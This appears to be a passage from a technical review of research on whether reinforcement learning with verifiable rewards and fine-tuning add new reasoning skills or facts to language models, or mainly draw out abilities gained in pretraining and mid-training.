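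With this sampling method, base models came close to the single-attempt scores of RLVR models on MATH500 and beat them on some other tests. Their answers also stayed more varied. This is stronger evidence for elicitation than a high pass@k, because the method selects answers without a program or person checking whether they are correct. However, it needs far more computing per answer. The models tested also included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised for maths, so although the results show that RLVR's gains on such models may come mostly from reweighting, they don't show that raw text alone supplied the answers.

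### Longer training and combined skills

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could give a model reasoning abilities its base model lacks. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, reports that it can. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep training from stalling, they penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains in pass@k were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak.

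This is hard to reconcile with the view that RLVR only reweights answers, but it doesn't contradict the measurements by Yue and colleagues, who tested mostly mathematics that their models could already do. If the base model solves 96% of a test within 256 attempts, only the remaining 4% of problems can show whether RLVR adds anything new. ProRL also started from a model that DeepSeek had already tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, not from a base model, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning can add to a model that has learned long reasoning from a teacher.

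To rule out earlier exposure, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a language model each one separately. One function might reverse a string and another might double every letter. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to combine pairs it hadn't practised together, and to handle longer chains than any in the training problems. The ability carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations. Further next-token training on the same kind of data didn't have these effects.

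Whether this counts as a new capability depends on whether combining known functions counts as one. The model already knew every function, and a language model has surely seen instructions to do one thing and then another. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore say that reinforcement learning only drew out a general tendency to carry out steps in order. But much of mathematics consists of combining known steps, so a method that teaches models to do this reliably would add more than a format.

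### Rewards that carry no information

If RLVR mostly elicits abilities a model already has, it might work even with bad rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
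| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss for each attempt) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen's answers at random gave almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. However, Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and the OLMo 2 models improved much only with correct ones. Correct rewards also had a clearer advantage for Qwen on AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

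Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to what they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and, unable to run it, made up the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the paper gives 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another, and the lower figure is consistent with the overall score. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same opening cut the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model reasons worse in code than in words.

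The starting score was also unusually sensitive to the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. A gain of that size can evidently come from a change in how the model answers, though some of it may only reflect how poorly the default prompt worked on a good model.

### Why a coin toss might help

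With random rewards, good and bad answers have the same expected advantage of zero, so at first sight training should lead nowhere in particular. Shao and colleagues blame a detail of GRPO called clipping. The algorithm maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where A is the advantage and ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. With ε at 0.2, a token that had a probability of 2% gets no further credit once it passes 2.4%, but a bad reward can still push it down. A token at 85% has a limit of 102%, which it can never reach. On average, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math is Python. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

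Later work disputes this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. It attributes stronger models' gains to their writing fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. Others suspect that the models saw the test questions in training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500's problems word for word when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

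In all three explanations, the result depends on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* draws a similar conclusion and warns that gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### What the starting models had seen

Nearly all of this evidence comes from released base models, and developers have disclosed little about how those models learned to reason. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5-Math describes using an earlier, instruction-tuned maths model to generate pretraining data on a large scale. Shao and colleagues conjecture that this data included many maths solutions with code. If so, Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a "base" model only in a loose sense, and its response to random rewards is evidence about training on purpose-made maths data rather than on raw text. Llama 3's pretraining ended with annealing,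 and neither Meta nor Alibaba appears to have released a checkpoint from before such a stage.

The OLMo models do have such checkpoints. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied 500 steps of reinforcement learning to checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo 2 7B. They tested them on newly generated school-maths problems, which can't have leaked into the training data.

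Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, the raw base model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised that by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, the model started at 13.5% and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Results varied widely across the eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

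So the raw base model needed rewards for correct answers to improve, while the mid-trained one sometimes improved with random rewards. As with prompting, testing only the mid-trained checkpoint would hide what mid-training had contributed. The GSM8K problems in OLMo 2's mid-training mix may explain much of the gain from random rewards, but the effect varied widely. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw so little improvement in the released OLMo 2 base, which they also tested on harder problems.

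Mao and colleagues then gave the raw and mid-trained checkpoints the same written attempts with the same random rewards. The mid-trained model gained an average of 4.5 points, against 0.6 for the raw model, when the attempts came from the raw model, and 13.7 against 2.9 when they came from the mid-trained one. Both models saw the same number of wrong answers that earned a reward by chance, so that number can't explain the difference in their gains.

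In another test, they replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. One run still raised a mid-trained checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned mathematics from random tokens and random rewards, so the gain must have come from what it had already learned. However, this was the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires the answer key.

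Accuracy before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to how much a checkpoint would improve. Two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% of the problems solved reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues haven't yet measured pass@k for these checkpoints. That would show whether the one that improved more could already solve more problems when given many attempts, or only learned more readily from the training.

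### Exact instructions

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR beyond maths, teaching models to follow rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. They started from both released base models and models that had already had supervised and preference tuning. IFEval tests 25 kinds of rule that were also in the training data, while IFBench tests 58 that were not.

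| Model family | IFEval: from base / from tuned model | IFBench: from base / from tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 / 92.2 | 54.1 / 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 / 89.1 | 53.7 / 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 / 74.5 | 46.6 / 44.6 |

The base models nearly matched the tuned ones on IFEval and beat them on IFBench, so earlier tuning was evidently not necessary for learning to follow exact rules. The lead on IFBench may come from the set-up, since the base models used a template that made them reason first and apparently had room for much longer responses. Pyatkin and colleagues couldn't score the base models before training, because the models had no chat template, so it is unclear how much of the skill RLVR added. Their mid-training may also have included instruction data, as OLMo 2's certainly did.

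The training was very narrow. Qwen2.5 7B trained from its base scored 15.3% on GSM8K, while the Llama-based model, which had already been tuned, scored 83.2%. Yet Shao and colleagues found that the same Qwen base solved 41.6% of MATH500, a much harder test, before any reinforcement learning. The model almost certainly hadn't lost its ability to do school maths. Pyatkin and colleagues found that this kind of training can make a model put the rules before the task. In one of their examples, the model answers a maths question about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords over and over.

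## How reasoning data before post-training changes what reinforcement learning adds

Mao and colleagues' comparison of OLMo checkpoints shows that earlier training matters, but not which part of it, because the Allen Institute changed more than one thing between checkpoints. Researchers can find out which part matters by choosing the earlier data themselves and then applying the same reinforcement learning to every model. Few can afford full-size pretraining runs, so most have trained very small models or added a mid-training stage to a released base model.

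### Word problems graded by length

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch only on synthetic word problems. Their software generates a graph of quantities, each of which depends on earlier ones through basic arithmetic, and turns it into a story about a zoo, a group of schools or a film festival. In one problem, a city has 3 high schools, the same number of elementary schools and 2 medical schools, and its total of 8 determines the number of medical schools in another city. They measure a problem's difficulty by the number of operations in its graph.

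Each training problem comes with a worked solution that defines one quantity per step. The model learns this layout, so software can rebuild a graph from its solution and check each quantity's value and dependencies. An answer counts as correct only if every step and the final number match. The AIME solution in which two arithmetic errors cancelled out would score zero under this check.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. After pretraining, the model could solve nearly all such problems at least once in 128 attempts. It sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. They then ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) on about 200,000 samples, in separate runs for four ranges of difficulty.

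On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 whichever range of problems it trained on, but never raised pass@128. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by as much as 42%, but only when the training problems were slightly too hard for the model. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20. When the training problems were all within the pretraining range, or all had 17 to 20 operations, the reward soon stopped rising. This is expected with GRPO, which learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem.

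Zhang and colleagues use this to reconcile the conflicting studies of RLVR. They argue that Yue and colleagues are right, and so are the studies that found new skills, because the two sides tested problems that pretraining had covered to different degrees.

Another experiment kept the reinforcement learning the same and changed the pretraining data. As the share of problems from the harder end of the pretraining range grew, the models got better both before and after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning contributed less. Its largest contribution, more than 22 points of pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, came when a fifth of the pretraining problems were hard. The same reinforcement learning can therefore appear to add new ability or only to refine existing ability, depending on the pretraining data.

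### A flat pass@k curve with no raw text behind it

Suppose an outsider received only the pretrained model and its RL-trained version, and tested both on problems with up to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning would raise single-attempt accuracy but leave pass@128 unchanged. The outsider would conclude that reinforcement learning had only made existing answers more likely, and might add, following LIMA, that the model had learned to reason in pretraining.

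This is true only of the stage's name. Its data consisted entirely of worked solutions to the type of problem on the test, in the format the test requires, with no web pages, books or encyclopedia articles. In the terms used for larger models, the stage was closer to a huge mid-training stage, or to supervised fine-tuning from random weights.

A flat pass@k curve therefore shows that the model had an ability before reinforcement learning began, but not whether the ability came from raw text or from demonstrations. Released base models are usually trained on both, and developers seldom disclose the proportions. Reinforcement learning on such a model may look superficial because the model had already learned to reason from demonstrations.

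This doesn't affect the version of the hypothesis defined by stage, which counts everything before the released base model as pretraining. It removes a common argument for the version defined by data type, which attributes a model's abilities to raw text, but it isn't evidence against that version. Zhang and colleagues had no model trained on ordinary prose about arithmetic, so their experiment can't show how much reasoning such prose would have taught.

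### How much exposure a new setting needs

Because the problems were set in stories, Zhang and colleagues could also test whether a model that had learned to reason about zoos could learn to reason about schools through reinforcement learning. Pretraining included zoo problems of up to 20 operations, but only two-operation problems about schools. The researchers varied the share of school problems in pretraining, then ran reinforcement learning on equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations.

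When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to them. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation school problems. It had apparently learned the vocabulary and the simplest steps from the short school problems in pretraining, and reinforcement learning could combine these with the longer reasoning it had learned from zoo problems.

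One percent here is 100 million tokens, more than a hundred times the size of LIMA's tuning set. The share needed also varies. In another run, 0.1% was enough for considerable transfer when the school problems covered the full range of difficulty, even when reinforcement learning used no school problems. The models that had seen only two-operation school problems, at 1%, did need some school problems in reinforcement learning. Raising the share of school problems in that stage to 10% raised these models' pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points.

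These results support the idea that reinforcement learning needs some earlier exposure to build on, but they don't show that this exposure has to come in pretraining. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on two-operation school problems might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Splitting a compute budget

Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning for the same amount of computing. For a model with P parameters, ordinary training costs about 6P operations per token. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes the token (2P), a frozen reference copy evaluates it (2P), and the update costs another 6P. Each token therefore costs 10P, or 5/3 as much as in ordinary training. The cost of reinforcement learning in ordinary training tokens is

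T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L,

where N is the number of problems, r is the number of attempts at each (6) and L is the length of problem and answer together (2,048 tokens).

The main text compares 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 steps of reinforcement learning at 1,024 problems per step. Those 100 steps are equivalent to 2.1 billion tokens under the formula. An appendix table agrees with the formula, equating about 1 billion tokens with 50 steps. Either the main text contains a mistake, or the run with reinforcement learning alone used twice the compute. The comparison may also be off in the other direction. L is the length of the longest problem and answer the set-up allows, so the formula probably overstates the compute reinforcement learning uses on shorter ones.

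The best way to split the budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the test. Spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which both methods trained on. The reverse split gave the best pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It also gave the best pass@128 on these harder problems with a budget of 4.2 billion tokens, but with 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning with no mid-training did best.

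The paper's headline claim is that mid-training plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. This number appears only in a caption, with no indication of whether it is relative or in percentage points, or whether it refers to pass@1 or pass@128. Given the results at larger budgets, it can't hold for both measures at every budget.

The term "mid-training" also obscures a difference between the two methods' training signals. Mid-training gave the model complete worked solutions, while reinforcement learning only scored the model's own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on those solutions would have used nearly the same loss and probably produced much the same result. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a model benefits from demonstrations before reinforcement learning, but weak evidence that those demonstrations require a separate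 mid-training stage.

### Making Llama respond like Qwen

Researchers had noticed that, at larger scale, reinforcement learning improved Qwen base models much more than Llama ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *OctoThinker* by training Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on the same roughly 8,000 maths problems. Qwen's scores rose on easy and hard tests, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama's scores rose only slightly, and on GSM8K they fell. Its responses typically opened with an empty answer box and then repeated themselves until they reached the 4,096-token limit.

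They asked whether mid-training could change this. They trained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens each, varying the data mixture, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. Mathematical web pages alone helped considerably if they came from the MegaMath-Web-Pro corpus, but only marginally if they came from FineMath-4plus. Replacing a tenth of the web pages with short worked solutions did not improve the model's performance after reinforcement learning. Long solutions that included checking and backtracking raised scores but made training unstable.

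Including 1% general instruction data in the mixture helped the short solutions take effect, but only after about 200 steps. It didn't stabilise training on the long solutions. To do that, Wang and colleagues had to change the prompt and raise the length limit in stages. Some of Llama's trouble therefore concerned the form of its answers, which models learn during alignment according to LIMA's hypothesis. Llama needed some alignment before reinforcement learning could do much.

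The web pages that helped were heavily processed, so their benefit is not clear evidence for raw text. Wang and colleagues built a larger version of the better corpus by having an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama grade pages for their usefulness in studying mathematics, training a filter on the grades and having the same model refine the text. They leave to future work the question of how much of the effect comes from question-and-answer format and how much from content.

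For their final models, they trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, at a constant learning rate. They then continued training from that checkpoint in three runs of 20 billion tokens each, with a falling learning rate. The data for all three runs contained 10% instruction data and about 30% worked solutions, which were long in one run, short in another and a mix of both in the third. The table gives scores before reinforcement learning, with worked examples in the prompt.

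| 3-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% | 7.4% |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0% | 22.4% |
| Then long solutions | 56.1% | 25.8% |
| Then mixed solutions | 64.4% | 30.8% |
| Then short solutions | 63.3% | 31.4% |

After reinforcement learning, the model trained on long solutions matched Qwen2.5-3B. The other two finished slightly behind, especially on hard tests, although they had been ahead before it. Similarly, in an earlier trial with 100 billion tokens of web text, checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens had comparable scores as base models, but the later one was better after reinforcement learning. So scores before post-training do not always reflect the full effect of mid-training.

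Llama was trained on 220 billion tokens before it responded in this way, and a few thousand problems then raised its scores. The long-solution run included about 6 billion tokens of worked reasoning, some of it from a collection distilled from DeepSeek's models. Familiarity with similar problems probably helped too, because Wang and colleagues found that worked solutions built from datasets such as GSM8K and MATH prepared a model better than solutions gathered from the web. The result makes it plausible that Qwen was trained on similar data, but this is unconfirmed because Alibaba has not published the data.

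### Reasoning data in pretraining or in fine-tuning

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested the effect of including reasoning data from the start of pretraining, which mid-training a finished base model can't show. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, they pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general data, which included web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning data in question-and-answer form made up 20% of the mixture. One of these drew its reasoning data from a large, varied collection of 336 billion tokens, another from a small set of 1.2 million long, careful solutions, and the third from both.

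They then fine-tuned all four models on the small set. To test whether the first model could catch up, they also gave it twice as much fine-tuning.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average before fine-tuning | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with double fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, careful set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

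The second average is lower because it covers harder tests. Even with twice the fine-tuning, the first model scored below the weakest of the others. Adding the small set to the large one made no difference to the score before fine-tuning but raised the score after fine-tuning by four points.

The paper overstates the gain from doubling the fine-tuning. It gives the model's score after normal fine-tuning as 26.6, which implies a gain of more than seven points. But 26.6 seems to be an average over several fine-tuning sets, as the matching figure for the other models is. Another table gives the like-for-like score as 29.9, so the gain was about four points.

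A single doubling of fine-tuning is too little to support Akter and colleagues' claim that they have proved the catch-up hypothesis false. Another gain of four points would have carried the model past the weakest of its three rivals, but not close to the other two. The small set has 1.2 million examples and normal fine-tuning already used 4.8 million samples, so doubling the fine-tuning probably meant more passes over the same solutions.

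The amounts of reasoning data also differed greatly. The early data came to 200 billion tokens, and even the doubled fine-tuning data probably contained far fewer. To isolate the effect of timing, the experiment would have had to give the first model the same 200 billion tokens at the end.

In the last step, Akter and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model without reasoning data in pretraining and to the one with both sets. The first then averaged 37.9 over eight tests and the second 56.7, and on the 2024 AIME problems they scored 12.3% and 45.2%. The paper's tables suggest that the gap narrowed at this stage, although Akter and colleagues write that it kept growing. On the four maths tests they used both before and after reinforcement learning, the first model's average rose from 42.8 to 46.1 and the second's from 64.7 to 64.8, which reduced the gap from about 22 points to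 19.

Reinforcement learning added very little here, and almost nothing to the model trained on reasoning data early, so by the usual test it was superficial. But that model's lead came from about 200 billion tokens of questions with worked answers. If raw text supplied capabilities and demonstrations supplied only format, one round of fine-tuning on good solutions should have removed most of that lead.

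This is the best large-scale evidence so far against the version of the hypothesis defined by data type, but it has the same gap as Liu and colleagues' mid-training experiments. The reasoning data was 56% mathematics and 17% code, and it replaced general text, so the second model was also trained on more mathematics and code.

### When the better base model ends up worse

OctoThinker's runs swapped rank after reinforcement learning. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report another reversal, in a controlled setting. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of text and 510 million tokens of reasoning puzzles with perfect solutions. Staged training used the text first, then the puzzles, then reinforcement learning on puzzles that combined the same operations in new ways. Their "unified training" mixed puzzles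 into the last part of pretraining and, in most runs, kept mixing them in during reinforcement learning.

Before reinforcement learning, the reference model from staged training was more accurate than every unified model on puzzles of the sizes seen in training. After reinforcement learning, the best unified models were more accurate than the reference model, both on those puzzles and on larger ones that no model had trained on.

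Forgetting may explain the unified models' later lead. Staged mid-training made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text and at general tests, which may have left reinforcement learning with less to build on. The unified models stayed close to a model trained on text alone. But the best unified models also kept seeing worked solutions during reinforcement learning, so their lead might not come from a better starting point. At intermediate compute budgets, staged training reached higher accuracy than unified training.

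The paper's theory bears on an earlier question, whether the training objective could mark the line between pretraining and alignment. Let p(x) be the probability that the model solves problem x, and let π⁺ be the distribution of its correct answers only. Then

∇ log p(x) = E_{y∼π⁺(·|x)} [∇ log π(y | x)].

The right-hand side is what next-token training computes when the text is the model's own correct answers, so raising the log-probability of success is the same as fine-tuning the model on those answers. In practice, each correct attempt gets a weight of 1 divided by the success rate, and wrong attempts get a weight of zero. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, each of the two gets a weight of 4.

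Song and colleagues conclude that the division into stages is not fundamental, and treat staged training as a special case in which the data mixture changes abruptly. That seems right for objectives of this kind, and it weakens the distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning that Singh preferred. GRPO is harder to fit into this account because it also makes wrong answers less likely. However the stages are described, the model writes the text it learns from in reinforcement learning, while someone else writes it in supervised training. Whether a model can learn a skill from its own attempts, without ever reading a demonstration, therefore remains a real question.

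### Skills that are hard to add later

Post-training may be unable to teach some skills that earlier training left out. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied error correction with synthetic school-maths problems similar to those of Zhang and colleagues. A model they pretrained only on error-free solutions still made mistakes, usually by starting on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

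The pretrained model easily learned to notice mistakes. After a very small change to its weights, it could tell with over 99% accuracy whether a step was wrong, so it must already have had most of what it needed. To teach models to correct mistakes as well, Ye and colleagues wrote solutions in which a wrong step is immediately followed by an admission and the right step. Models pretrained on these solutions became more accurate than models pretrained on the same number of tokens without errors, even when about half the steps had an error inserted. But the model already pretrained on flawless solutions didn't become significantly more accurate when they fine-tuned it on solutions with corrections using small adapters (LoRA). Fine-tuning all the weights worked if there was enough data, though they remark that this "resembles continued pretraining".

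Allen-Zhu (2025) makes the point more strongly in a later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, writing that fine-tuning the whole model fails to teach error correction unless it runs for about as long as pretraining. This describes the 2024 experiments rather than a new measurement. It sounds more pessimistic than the original paper's summary, which says that full fine-tuning is effective with sufficient data.

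Part 4.2 measures a skill that models mostly failed to learn from web text. Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens from a filtered and partly rewritten web corpus. The test gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of those others. Almost all the models scored close to 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing among the stated years. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

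When there was no unrelated text, all the one-trillion-token models scored at least 99% on an easier version in which the text gives the person's birth year directly. So they understood the question and the form of the answer. They lacked the ability to connect two statements, which is a capability in LIMA's sense, and they had barely begun to learn it from a trillion tokens of good web text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples to pretraining from early on. But he didn't fine-tune these models, so it is unknown whether a few thousand examples would have been enough to teach them this ability.

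These results support the hypothesis's claim that a short final stage can't do much for a model that lacks a skill. But they also suggest that ordinary text may not provide the skill, and that developers may have to include demonstrations in what they call pretraining.

### What small synthetic models can support

Much of the cleanest evidence comes from models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, trained on a single kind of puzzle. These limits hardly matter for some purposes, such as the argument about flat pass@k curves. That argument needs only one counterexample, a case in which the curve is flat and no raw text was involved, and a tiny model provides one.

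Allen-Zhu argues more broadly for small experiments. In earlier work, he found that adding short connections between neighbouring tokens improved models with under 100 million parameters, and the gain reappeared in Transformers with up to 8 billion. A small run took at most 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 40,000 for the largest ones. Training on puzzles also gives every model practice at the skill being tested, which reveals differences that would stay hidden if every model scored near zero. His results are good evidence that findings about network design carry over to larger models, but much weaker evidence about whether the effects of training stages do.

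The quantities are the least likely to carry over to larger models. School problems made up 1% of 10 billion tokens, in a world with two settings and a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens. Nobody has tested whether a larger model would need the same share of its data, the same number of examples, or neither. A model trained on much of the web has also been exposed to schools, zoos and arithmetic in many combinations, so "no prior exposure" applies to almost no everyday subject.

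The split of compute between stages is also unusual. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples takes as much compute as ordinary training on 4.2 billion tokens, or about two fifths of their pretraining. That is a far larger proportion than EngGPT2's post-training took. Reinforcement learning may have extended the small model's reach partly because there was so much of it, and a developer who uses far less might see only the rise in pass@1.

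In larger experiments too, OctoThinker and NVIDIA's models did better after reinforcement learning when they had been trained on suitable reasoning data earlier. Song and colleagues also repeated part of their study with a 760-million-parameter model and a realistic mixture of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning. Mixing this data into reinforcement learning still reduced forgetting, but it did not clearly improve accuracy as it had in the puzzle experiments. Maths accuracy stayed about the same or fell very slightly as the data's share grew.

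## Whether post-training adds facts or changes internal mechanisms

A model's maths score can rise because it answers in a better way or because it has become better at maths, and most experiments so far can't fully separate the two. Facts make a cleaner test, because changing how a model answers can't teach it the birthplace of someone it has never read about. Researchers can also compare a model's internal workings before and after post-training to see whether tuning built something new or changed how strongly the model uses what it already had.

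### What new facts cost

Raghavendra's tuning on recent news showed that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can add facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how readily it does so and with what side effects. They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and simple questions, such as where a town is or who founded an organisation. Before tuning, they asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, and sorted the known facts by how reliably it answered correctly.

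They then tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. With further passes it learned the unknown facts too, and its accuracy fell. A linear formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

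accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the share of the tuning set consisting of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half costs about 4 points.

The next table shows results when all the tuning facts came from one category. Each cell gives accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Facts used for tuning | All test questions | Test facts the base model reliably knew |
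|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Known with some prompts only | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After 50 passes of training only on facts it didn't already know, the model wrongly answered more than 40% of the questions it had previously answered most reliably.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, but that tuning teaches "more than just style or format". Their best evidence for the second claim is the difference between the first two rows. On test facts that the base model answered correctly with only some prompts, accuracy was 69.9% after tuning on similar facts and 60.1% after tuning on reliably known ones. Neither tuning set contained the test facts, so tuning didn't supply them. Both sets had the same question-and-answer format, so format can't explain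 the difference. Tuning seems to have improved recall of facts that the model already partly knew, which is a kind of elicitation that LIMA's wording doesn't cover.

"Unknown" facts could also include some that the model had stored in a form it couldn't recall when asked, as the pre-instruction-tuning experiments suggest. But accuracy on unknown test facts never exceeded 3.2%, whichever category the model was tuned on, so practice at answering questions did not help the model recall many of them.

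### Where the new facts go

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models, with 8,000 reliably known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. In some runs, they trained only part of each layer. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. These are the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

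| Weights trained | Known training facts | New facts learned | Known facts outside the tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, without new facts in the data | 99.9% | not applicable | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights taught the model to answer in the required format but taught it almost no facts, while training only the feed-forward weights taught it both. The hypothesis's division between format and knowledge therefore seems to match the division between these weights only partly, since the feed-forward weights can learn format too.

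The loss of old facts was also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues first tuned a copy of the model for one pass on known facts, then penalised the model for drifting from that copy's token probabilities while it learned the new facts. The model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary tuning, and its accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 with ordinary tuning.

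One experiment tested why ordinary tuning did so much damage by training a model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The model learned up to a million of these facts perfectly. With about 200 possible countries, a million assignments contain roughly 7.6 million bits, so post-training can evidently add a lot of factual information. Learning a million realistic names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while learning codes lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

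Their explanation treats the model as a store that matches an internal representation of each subject, k, with the output direction of its answer, u. Learning that a new subject has answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject by approximately

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ⟨k_new, k_old⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is large when the two subjects have similar representations. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, while a random code has little effect on Milan. This may not be the whole story, because Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts also raised errors on kinds of questions that were absent from the tuning data. They suspect that the model was learning to answer without relying on what it knew.

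If Kaplan's account is right, post-training stores new facts in the same place as pretraining does, and in much the same way. The claim that facts come from pretraining would then reflect what developers usually do more than what tuning can do. Developers can also make the claim true by choosing tuning examples that match what the model has already learned. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta designed Llama 3's instruction tuning this way.

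### Leaving a subject out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about facts in *Deep Ignorance* by removing a subject from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using software to filter out documents on a dual-use area of biology, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered data. Each model had 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of annealing, which they equate with mid-training. The models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of the missing subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

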